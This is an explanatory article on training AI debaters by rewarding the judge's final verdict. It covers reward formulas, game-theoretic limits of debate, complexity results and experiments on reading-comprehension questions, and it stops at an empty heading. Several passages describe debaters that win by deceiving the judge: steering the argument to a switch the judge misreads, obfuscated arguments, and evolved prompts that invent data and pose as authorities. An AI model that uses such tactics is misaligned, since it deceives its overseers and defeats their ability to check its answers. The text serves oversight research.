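# Rewarding AI debaters by the judge's final verdict on moral questions

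## What does it mean to reward debaters by the judge's verdict?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two AI debaters argue for their answers to a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads the exchange and accepts one answer, and training rewards the debater who gave it.

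In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that a model receives for an output. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model learns whatever raises the number, including things the designer never wanted, so the exact rule that turns a judge's decision into a number matters a lot. The simplest rule is a *verdict reward*, which scores debaters only by which side the judge agrees with at the end.

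### Why train on a judge's opinion at all?

Some tasks have a *ground truth*, an answer known independently of the judge. A program can then reward the model by comparing its answer with the known one, so debate is unnecessary. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own experiments at Google DeepMind. They used mathematics problems with known solutions but kept the solutions out of debate training, to imitate tasks without known solutions. Their examples of such tasks include summaries of long documents, open-ended research and value judgments.

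The usual fallback is to have people rate a model's outputs and train on the ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a strong incentive to make little effort and give answers that only sound plausible. In a more ordinary example from the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, someone asks an AI system for a long report on public policy but cannot tell whether it is right without understanding the science behind it.

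Irving and his co-authors rank tasks by difficulty. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a picture. The next level is tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot doing a backflip. At the level above that, answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice alone. For these they suggest using a second AI system to look for the flaw. The first system can then reply, because the alleged flaw may not be real. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares this to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury.

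### The 2018 game, step by step

In its basic form the game runs like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a *zero-sum* game), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

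Both debaters can be copies of a single model that improves by playing against itself, as programs have done to learn Go. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer without the argument, on the theory that a model trained this way will open with an answer it could defend.

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and would win if the debate stopped there because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind.

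The debaters never list everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, and they don't need to. If both are good at foreseeing which lines of argument win, then Alice raised the passport because it was her strongest argument, and its failure is evidence that her other arguments would have failed too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which retells the game for readers outside computer science, follows another branch of the same dispute. Alice says Bali is too hot, and her opponent replies that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. She says Alaska is pleasant in summer, but her opponent points out that it is January, and Bali wins again. Unlike in a conversation between friends, Alice loses if she gives up on Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, because Bali has already beaten her original answer.

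All of this depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." According to the paper, if that claim is true, we can hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone).

A counting problem is a strong example of this claim. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. They continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge could never have done the full count, but Bob can still expose a false total. Irving and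 his co-authors prove more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can run only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory however long the computation takes. Given a single answer with a supporting argument and no opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

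"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. One debater named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debater whose digit the classifier then rated more likely won, so the reward depended only on the judge's verdict. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time on six pixels from a debate. But the debaters could not fake a pixel, and every image had a correct label. A debate about ethics gives the judge no comparable evidence and has no such label to check the verdict against. The paper itself asks whether debate could talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments or would only tell them what they wanted to hear.

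### Consultancy, the comparison with no opponent

Researchers test what the second debater contributes by removing it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a setup called *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The judges had to answer questions about short stories they had not read, and a random draw decided whether the consultant defended the right answer or a wrong one. The researchers meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where a rater who cannot tell true from false ends up rewarding whatever sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

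Consultancy is a rather easy baseline for debate to beat. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that such a win only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, built two tougher versions. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the results. In "double" consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must therefore come from rebuttal.

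### What "the judge decides who wins" leaves open

Step 4 of the game has the judge pick a winner but doesn't specify on what grounds. Suppose one debater argues that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and the other argues that it is not. After reading the transcript, the judge is 55% convinced that it is wrong.

A judge told to name the side they now believe will pick "wrong". If the judge were told to reward the most useful true statement instead, the debater arguing "not wrong" might win by bringing up the most informative fact. A judge told to reward the better argument might also favour that debater for answering every objection, while still leaning towards "wrong".

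The literature contains all of these instructions, often without noting how they differ. In the 2018 paper's sample wording, the reward goes to the agent who said "the most useful true thing", and the 2019 retelling keeps that idea and allows ties. In OpenAI's announcement, the question is which agent has the better argument. Barnes and colleagues had their judge decide whether a claim together with an objection was more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. They also told the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater caught lying should lose.

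Later experiments mostly use the judge's belief about the answer, probably because the questions have known answers and the researchers want to count how often the judge gets them right. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the reasoning was. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, explains that a judge may think debater A did a much better job and still report 50–50 because A's case was incomplete. A reward based on the verdict then gives A nothing extra for the better performance. Rewarding the better argument would be a different rule and would create different incentives.

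### The forms a verdict reward takes

Even after settling the instruction, designers can turn the same verdict into quite different rewards. Here is what the two debaters on the meat question receive when the judge ends at 55% for "wrong".

| Form of reward | Debater for "wrong" | Debater for "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 1 | 0 |
| Score from −1 to 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Share equal to the judge's confidence | 0.55 | 0.45 |
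| Logarithm (base 2) of that confidence | −0.86 | −1.15 |
| Negative Brier score | −0.405 | −0.605 |
| Average of eight votes, five for "wrong" | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The original rule scores each debate as a win or a loss, regardless of the margin. A debater gets the same reward whether the judge is 55% or 95% confident in its side, but moving the judge from 49% to 51% turns a loss into a win. Irving and colleagues expected this to encourage gambling, as it does in Go, where a player who is behind starts a risky fight because losing by more is no worse than losing by a little. A losing debater might gamble on a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or on misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested using the score from −1 to 1 instead, with one debater receiving the negative of the other's. The figures in the table assume that the score rises linearly with the judge's confidence.

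Arnesen and colleagues set each debater's reward equal to the judge's final confidence in its side. They also tried using the logarithm and the log-odds of that confidence. Models trained on those two versions won 41% and 42% of their debates against the model trained on plain confidence. These win rates measure how well the models compete, so they don't establish which reward produces the more truthful debater.

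The logarithm penalizes low probabilities more harshly. A debater scores about −4.3 if the judge ends up giving their answer a 5% probability, and minus infinity if the judge gives it zero. Sudhir and colleagues prefer the Brier score in practice because it stays finite. It takes the squared distance between the judge's probabilities and complete agreement with the debater.

Averaging over votes suits AI judges because a model can judge the same transcript repeatedly and reach different verdicts. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times, so a side that wins six votes gets a reward of 0.75 and the other side gets 0.25. If a judge is 55% convinced that an act is wrong, the reward depends on how it votes. If it votes "wrong" with probability 0.55 each time, the side arguing "wrong" gets an average reward of 0.55 over many debates, though the reward in any single debate is a multiple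 of one eighth, most often 0.5 or 0.625. If it always votes for the side it finds likelier, all eight votes go to "wrong" and the rewards are 1 and 0, as they would be with a single win-or-loss verdict.

None of these formulas has a term for whether the answer is correct. The 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues illustrates this well because it scored the judge as well as the debaters. A debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. The judge's score was log₂ of the probability given to the *correct* answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. On the meat question, the debaters' scores could still be computed, but the judge's could not be until somebody supplied the correct answer.

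The formulas also leave out the judge's belief before the debate, called the *prior*. Suppose one debater for "not wrong" faces a judge who is 90% sure that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and persuades them down to 55%. Another debater for the same side faces a judge who starts at 20% and rises to 55% during the debate. Under the confidence rule, both debaters receive a reward of 0.45.

### Assigned sides and chosen sides

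A debater may have an *assigned side*, where the experimenter chooses the answer it must defend, or a *chosen side*, where it picks the answer itself. In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their sides. Irving and his co-authors counted this as a safety feature because both debaters may give the same answer and neither has to lie.

Most experiments have assigned each debater a side. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, this guarantees that someone defends the wrong one, so researchers can see whether the judge resists it. A second reason came up at the *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* talk, when an audience member asked why debate could not work more like peer review, with people arguing for what they believe. The speaker answered that we can usually assume a person who volunteers to defend a claim believes it, but that we shouldn't assume this of a language model.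 A criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, seemed the closer comparison.

Some arrangements leave part of the choice of position to the models. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) define "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given unprompted and the other must take the opposite side. In "open consultancy", the lone consultant argues for its own answer. In the 2026 mathematics study, one copy of the model proposes a solution and another criticises it, and neither is assigned an answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) asks models which position they would rather defend on subjective questions.

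Under a verdict reward, it matters a lot whether the debater is assigned its answer or chooses it. A debater assigned to "not wrong" can only learn to argue for "not wrong" more effectively. If it chooses its opening answer, the same reward also trains that choice, and over many debates the model drifts toward whichever answer judges end up accepting. After training, users get that opening answer without the rest of the debate.

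## Which answers win when reward follows the judge's final belief?

If debaters choose their own answers, rewarding them by the verdict trains them to give whatever answers judges end up accepting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) identifies those answers in a simple game called *feature debate*.

A *world* in this game is a long list of facts, called features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Take a used car. Its features include the mileage, the wear on the brakes and the rust under the doors. The question could be how likely the car is to last five more years. The features together fix the true answer, t, which is a number from 0 to 1. The game then goes as follows:

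1. Both debaters see the question and every feature. The judge sees only the question, but knows how common each kind of world is. This knowledge is the judge's prior.
2. The debaters simultaneously name their answers, a₁ and a₂, each between 0 and 1.
3. A random draw decides who starts. They take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N of them.
4. The judge updates the prior on the revealed features and arrives at a final belief, f. This is the average true answer across all the worlds that still fit, with likelier worlds counting for more.
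5. Debater 1 receives |f − a₂| − |f − a₁|. Debater 2 receives the negative of that.

A debater gains nothing by lying about a feature, because the judge can inspect one feature per debate and the opponent can point to the false claim. Kovařík and Carey therefore leave lies out of the analysis, and their debaters can only choose which true facts to show. Their naive judge treats each fact as if it had come up by chance.

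The reward goes to the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief, f, and doesn't depend directly on the truth, t. Suppose the truth is 1.0 but the judge ends at 0.7. An answer of 0.6 misses the judge's belief by 0.1, and an answer of 1.0 misses it by 0.3. The debater who said 0.6 earns the difference, 0.2, and the debater who told the truth loses the same amount. The best answer would have been 0.7, which correctly predicts the judge's final belief. The truth affects the reward only by limiting which facts the debaters can reveal.

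This reward is similar to those used elsewhere. If the only permitted answers are 1 ("yes") and 0 ("no"), the debater for "yes" receives f − (1 − f), or 2f − 1, which is the linear score from −1 to 1.

### How far argument can move the judge

To forecast f, a debater has to work out how the argument will go. The debater with the higher answer wants f to be high, and the other wants it low. Suppose both argue as well as anyone could. If the debater who wants a high f starts and the opponent gets the last word, the judge ends at some belief L. If they swap places, the judge ends at H. In symbols, where i₁, i₂ and so on are the features revealed in turn:

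L = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over the second-last feature, min over the last, of f

H = min over i₁, max over i₂, …, min over the second-last feature, max over the last, of f

L is never above H, because speaking last can't hurt in this game. The main result is that the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H. Say L is 0.6, H is 0.8 and the truth is 1.0. A debater who answers 1.0 against an opponent at 0.7 loses 0.1 when speaking last and 0.3 when speaking first. Every answer from 0.6 to 0.8 does equally well on average, so the debaters could settle on 0.6 and be wrong by 0.4. In general, the largest possible error under optimal play is the distance from the truth to L or H, whichever is farther.

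So debate finds the truth when the range contains only the truth. Kovařík and Carey prove that this happens if the answer depends on at most N features. Either debater could then reveal all of them, whatever the opponent did, and the judge would end at exactly t. Neither can keep the judge anywhere else, so both should answer t from the start. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives a similar result from economics for lobbyists and lawyers. Each side is free to reveal everything, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so at equilibrium each does as well as it would under full disclosure.

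The guarantee can fail completely when a question depends on N + 1 features, one too many. For some such questions, the debate error in the worst world is 1, the largest possible. For others, the error averages ½ over all worlds, which is no better than answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question.

The guarantee also needs facts that the judge can check. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analysed a competitive debate in which messages don't directly affect the debaters' payoffs and the judge can't verify them. That game always has an equilibrium where the messages carry no information about the answer, so even a perfectly rational judge does no better than without the debate. They call this a worst case, since other equilibria can be informative and some experiments seem to have reached them.

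### Questions that are hard to debate

Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question that debate handles badly when it is too short. Each resembles something that happens in ordinary arguments.

They call a question *unfair* when one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose the question is whether every one of a car's N + 1 parts works, and they all do. The honest debater can show only N working parts, while the opponent talks about something irrelevant, such as the paint. One part remains unseen, so the judge's final belief is the prior probability that this part works. If parts of that kind nearly always fail, the judge's belief ends near 0, although the true answer is 1.

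A less naive judge would do much better here. The opponent could have won outright by showing a single broken part but talked about paint instead, so the judge could infer that there probably isn't a broken part. The holiday example in the 2018 proposal relies on the same kind of inference from what a strong debater failed to bring up. The failure therefore comes partly from the judge's naivety, not only from the payoff.

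*Unstable* questions are ones where the next fact could always overturn the verdict. For example, suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its switches are up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. A judge who knows the position of all but one switch still can't tell whether the lamp is on, and stays at 50%. When there are more than N switches, either debater can keep the judge at 50% by leaving switches unmentioned. The only optimal answer is then 0.5, which is always wrong by half because the lamp is either on or off. This failure is fairly mild because the judge learns nothing but isn't misled.

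A lopsided prior makes it worse. Suppose all five switches are up, but the judge gives each only a 1% chance of being up. The judge starts out 5% confident that the lamp is on. As the debaters reveal the switches one by one, that confidence moves to 96%, 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%. A debate that ends after four switches leaves the judge 99% sure of the wrong answer. If the prior were correct, all five switches would be up only about once in ten billion cases, so this example is little reason to give up on debate. But Kovařík and Carey point out that such behaviour might become normal if the judge's prior is wrong.

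*Distracting* evidence uses up the time the judge is willing to spend. Suppose one debater reveals that the manufacturer recalled the car under debate for a dangerous airbag, and the judge's opinion of the car drops sharply. The honest debater then has to spend a turn showing that a garage replaced the airbag. The judge had thought an airbag problem unlikely from the start, so the two facts together leave the judge's original opinion unchanged, but the honest debater has used a turn. If the rebuttal needs several facts, a single distraction can take several turns to answer. A debater with enough distractions can stall until time runs out and the judge goes with a first impression.

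Limited time does less damage if the judge can pick the winner by a rule other than final belief. In an example from *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), a politician wants to know whether past minimum-wage rises went along with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, one for each side, submit four historical cases each, and the politician verifies all eight. Both sides can always find four cases, so the politician learns nothing from only reading them. But suppose one economist has 32 cases to choose from and the other has 8. The politician can announce an arbitrary preference in advance, say for countries with seven letters in their names, and the economist with more cases will be more likely to satisfy it.

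Heckett and Conitzer also consider a more thorough version, in which the judge ranks all possible submissions at random beforehand and the higher-ranked submission wins. An economist with 32 cases can assemble 35,960 different sets of four, while one with 8 cases can assemble only 70, so the economist with weaker evidence holds the top-ranked set about 0.2% of the time. The ranking is impractically long (the politician's 200 historical periods allow about 65 million sets), and the method assumes that the better side has more verifiable cases. Still, it shows that some of the trouble comes from rewarding debaters by the judge's belief, not from keeping the debate short.

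### Swapping the order of speakers

A designer can also check for a wide range from L to H by running the same debate in both orders and comparing each debater's rewards. If both answers lie inside the range, whoever speaks second earns |a₁ − a₂|. With a range of 0.6 to 0.8 and answers at its two ends, each debater wins 0.2 when speaking last and loses 0.2 when speaking first. A large difference is a warning sign because it means the range is wide. The truth can't be close to both ends of a wide range, so the worst-case error is at least half its width.

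A small difference between L and H proves much less. In the car parts example, the honest debater shows N working parts and the opponent shows none, whoever goes first, so L and H are equal, but the verdict can still be almost completely wrong. The lamp with evenly likely switches also passes the test, because the judge stays at 50% in either order and is wrong by half. Swapping the speakers detects debates in which the last word changes the verdict, as it can when the judge expects every switch to be down, but not debates that leave the judge with the same wrong belief whoever speaks last.

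Real judges can also favour the last speaker. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had its debaters speak simultaneously because earlier work had found that taking turns can bias a judge toward the second speaker. Irving and colleagues had suggested this remedy, as well as judging two debates with the speaking order reversed in the second, or giving one side a head start like the 6.5 points the second player gets in Go. They also proposed asking for the judge's opinion partway through. If every new statement still swings the judge at the end of the debate, debate isn't working on that question.

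### When arguments add up, and the prior is wrong

In many decisions, people list pros and cons and give each item a fixed weight regardless of what else is on the list. Kovařík and Carey model this as *independent evidence*. Each fact is some number of times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, and the judge multiplies the odds on the claim by that number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

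final log-odds = log-odds of the prior + evidence for the claim − evidence against it

Each debater should present the strongest facts on their own side. The order no longer matters, L and H are equal, and the only optimal answer is the probability that corresponds to the summed strength of the facts presented. This sum can differ from the truth because it leaves out facts the debaters didn't have time for, but the omissions cancel if the leftover facts are equally strong on both sides.

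The prior is added to the sum once, and later rounds don't shrink it. For example, a judge might start out favouring the false side of a yes-or-no question. In each round, the false side's argument multiplies the odds on the false side by 1.5 and the true side's better argument divides them by 3, so the odds halve. The table shows these odds, with the judge's confidence in the false side in brackets.

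| | Prior of 4 to 1 | Prior of 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 4 (80%) | 16 (94%) |
| After one round | 2 (67%) | 8 (89%) |
| After two rounds | 1 (50%) | 4 (80%) |
| After three rounds | ½ (33%) | 2 (67%) |

The true side has the stronger argument in every round of both debates. In the first, the judge's prior is 4 to 1 against it, so it loses after one round, ties after two and wins after three. In the second, the prior is 16 to 1 against it, so it needs four rounds to tie and five to win. If both sides in the second debate run out of arguments after three rounds, the false side wins at 2 to 1, and more rounds wouldn't change that.

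If the debaters choose their own sides, both should give the false answer, because both can work out that the judge will end at 67% for it. A debater who switched to the truth would expect a score of −⅓. The debaters' freedom to agree, which Irving and colleagues counted as a safety feature, here keeps the judge from hearing the better argument. If the experimenter assigns sides, one debater argues for the truth but still loses.

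Unlike the judge in Kovařík and Carey's paper, the judge in the table can be confidently mistaken about a whole class of questions. Their judge has a *correct* prior, meaning that the judge's expectations match how often each kind of world occurs. If such a judge favours one side at 16 to 1, that side is right in 16 out of 17 similar cases, so a debater who backs it is usually backing the truth. Kovařík and Carey mention judges with mistaken priors but leave the analysis to future work. Only experiments can show how stubborn real judges' priors are.

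A judge can sometimes safely end a debate early when the debaters have independent evidence. Such debaters have no reason to save their best facts for later, so each side's remaining facts should be no stronger than the last one it revealed. If a side's latest fact tripled the odds in its favor, two more could multiply them by nine at most. The judge can stop if that wouldn't be enough to change the winner.

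### The complexity result, and the step it depends on

In feature debate, the judge learns only the individual facts that the debaters reveal. In the original 2018 proposal, a debater can also make a broad claim and then has to defend whichever part the opponent attacks, which gives that proposal much of its power.

Suppose the lamp has 1,024 switches and the debaters keep halving the dispute, as they did when counting primes. Alice says whether an odd or even number of switches are up in each half, and Bob picks a half where she is wrong. After ten steps they are arguing about a single switch, and the judge looks at it. A feature debate of the same length would have left the judge at 50%. Kovařík and Carey regard high-level claims like Alice's as critical to the success of debate and list them among the main things their model lacks.

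Irving and colleagues' theorem generalises this. They replace the judge with a fast computer program (in technical terms, one that runs in polynomial time) that reads the debate and accepts or rejects Alice's answer. If Alice speaks once and has no opponent, she can win when there *exists* a statement that the program accepts. This covers the problems in NP. If Bob may reply, she needs a statement that the program accepts *whatever* Bob says next. Adding more turns produces a longer chain:

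there is a statement x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a statement x₂ such that … the program accepts

By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to a chain of this form whose length grows at most polynomially with the size of the question. Alice can therefore force a win exactly when her answer is right. Nobody has to explore every possible debate, because two perfect players choose the one that decides the question.

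The judge may need to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge has to inspect in *Debate is efficient with your time*. In their method, one debater, Alice, writes down every step of a computation. The other, Bob, points at one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to find Bob's step and three more to check it.

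All of this requires the judge to get the last step right. Even if the judge is right about 1,023 switches out of 1,024, a debater who knows the exception can win with the wrong answer every time by steering the argument to it. Suppose Alice knows that the judge misreads switch 412. She can give the wrong answer about the lamp and, at every stage, tell the truth about the half without switch 412 and lie about the half that contains it. Bob has to challenge the lie each time, because challenging a true claim would lose him the debate. When they reach switch 412, the judge misreads it and Alice wins.

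In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in training. They study debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from a series of verdicts. When a learner trains on ordinary labelled examples and a few labels are wrong, its error rate can settle at roughly the share of wrong labels. Debate offers no such assurance. For any number d above 1, they construct a problem that a good learner can master after d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but where k bad verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. This is partly because the learner sees only verdicts on arguments, never the true answer.

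They also doubt that PSPACE is the right comparison. They argue that an AI system is unlikely to beat people by solving the hardest PSPACE problems, because no physical computer seems able to do that efficiently. Its advantage is more likely to come from facts and patterns it has learned and people haven't. Irving and colleagues themselves called the theorem only an analogy. They took it to suggest that debate works well when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and left open whether people are above it.

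The theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and a dishonest one can break an easy question into sub-claims so difficult that the honest one knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it appeared in experiments before anyone had a theory of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of finding the mistake. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins. However, Alice may also lose with a correct argument if its conclusion depends on tiny changes in those probabilities.

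*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that works for the same problems. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one if he picks at random from those she listed as supporting it. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob object to an argument that fragile, and Alice then loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim and they debate that. His chance of catching a lie shrinks at each level (three levels at 1 in 4 give 1 in 64), so the whole debate is repeated many times. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each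 debater, no matter what the other does.

In both protocols, a person still decides the last sub-claim, and the proofs assume that decision is correct. A debate about prime numbers ends with a number the judge can test, but one about whether eating meat is wrong may never narrow to something the judge can test.

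## On factual questions, do more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth?

Researchers have also tested debate on questions with known answers, using people and language models as debaters. In the experiments below, they gave debaters instructions or selected the most convincing of several arguments. They did not train debaters by reinforcement learning on the verdicts, which would be a harder test.

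### Early debates between people

Most of this work uses QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. The writers attached up to three short extracts from the story and earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, so they were in effect rewarded by the verdict. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. They did best when they saw only the extracts. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit, and a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

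The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of rebuttals and gave 16 carefully selected judges five minutes per decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with extracts alone, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. The difference could be due to chance, but debate hadn't helped. This may be partly because the judges in both experiments could open the story itself, and reading the arguments left them less time to read it.

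Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with judges who couldn't read the story and saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The highest accuracy they could realistically reach was about 92.5%, because a few questions had doubtful answers.

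Judges also read debates by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy, choosing the right answer 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were weak enough to reveal the right answer. In contrast, human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

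With the skilled debaters instead of the weak ones, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues took this as evidence that debate improves as debaters get better, although neither change is statistically significant on its own.

### Measuring persuasiveness and accuracy separately

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with a range of language models as debaters. They kept the hidden stories and used two measures.

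Their measure of persuasiveness starts from the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Since some answers are easier to defend, each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides, and the two results are averaged. A formula from chess then turns win rates into Elo ratings, E₁ and E₂:

chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

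A debater who is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and one who is 200 points ahead should win 76%. Calculating these win rates doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Rewarding debaters by the judge's verdict would reward exactly this ability to win.

Measuring judge accuracy requires knowing the correct answers. To measure it, Khan and colleagues had a debater argue against a copy of itself and counted how often the judge chose the correct side.

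Persuasiveness and judge accuracy don't have to rise together. Khan and colleagues also rated each model separately for debates where it defended the right answer and debates where it defended the wrong one, and judge accuracy depends on the gap between those two ratings. If a model rates 100 points higher when defending the right answer, a judge watching it debate a copy of itself should be right 64% of the time. If better arguments then add 300 points to both ratings, the model is far more persuasive but accuracy stays at 64%. Accuracy rises to 76% if the rating for defending the right answer gains 100 points more than the rating for defending the wrong one, and falls to 50% if it gains 100 points less.

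To create debaters of different strengths, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one a second model found most convincing. The second model hadn't read the story, so it could stand in for the judge. Some debaters also revised their drafts after criticism. These methods produced 20 debaters from four language models. Khan and colleagues rated them in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions.

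Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for models with higher overall ratings. The pattern also held with judges whose preferences were not used to select the arguments. The table gives judge accuracy for the strongest debaters, alongside the earlier results with people.

| Experts and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
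|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo experts, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is partly because a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so one who always wins leaves the judge right half the time. Debate has no such limit, since one side of every debate is right. But the limit on consultancy doesn't explain why picking the most convincing arguments helped wrong consultants more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to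 improve at defending false ones.

### Breeding strategies that win

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, applied more sustained pressure by evolving the debaters' instructions over 20 generations. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority and deception. For example, one prompt was to use data and another was to invent it. In each generation, debaters using the prompts competed in debates about QuALITY stories. They then discarded the lower-rated half of each family and had a language model write variations on the rest.

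Prompts with higher ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892. That figure comes from only ten questions and the smallest of the three models. It also covers every family of prompts, including a control bred to debate badly. Incoherent debaters probably lose and also leave the judge guessing, which would strengthen the correlation without telling us much about good debaters.

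A rerun of the tournament instead gave both debaters points whenever the judge answered correctly, which requires knowing the correct answers. Prompts selected this way often did better than prompts selected for persuasion on the questions used for selection, but lost more of that accuracy on new ones. With the smallest model and three selection questions, their accuracy dropped by 11.7 points on new questions, while that of prompts selected for persuasion rose by 2.3. With 100 selection questions, the two objectives differed by about three points at most, and the truth objective did slightly better for the middle-sized model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against tuning a debater to three known answers than for rewarding persuasion instead of truth.

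Rewarding debaters by the verdict may also favor deception. In an example run on 100 questions, the rational strategies led for most of the evolution, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The published deceptive prompts had grown from a few words into long instructions to pose as the leading authority and claim that experts overwhelmingly agree. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion shouldn't be the only objective.

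### What the hidden story contributes

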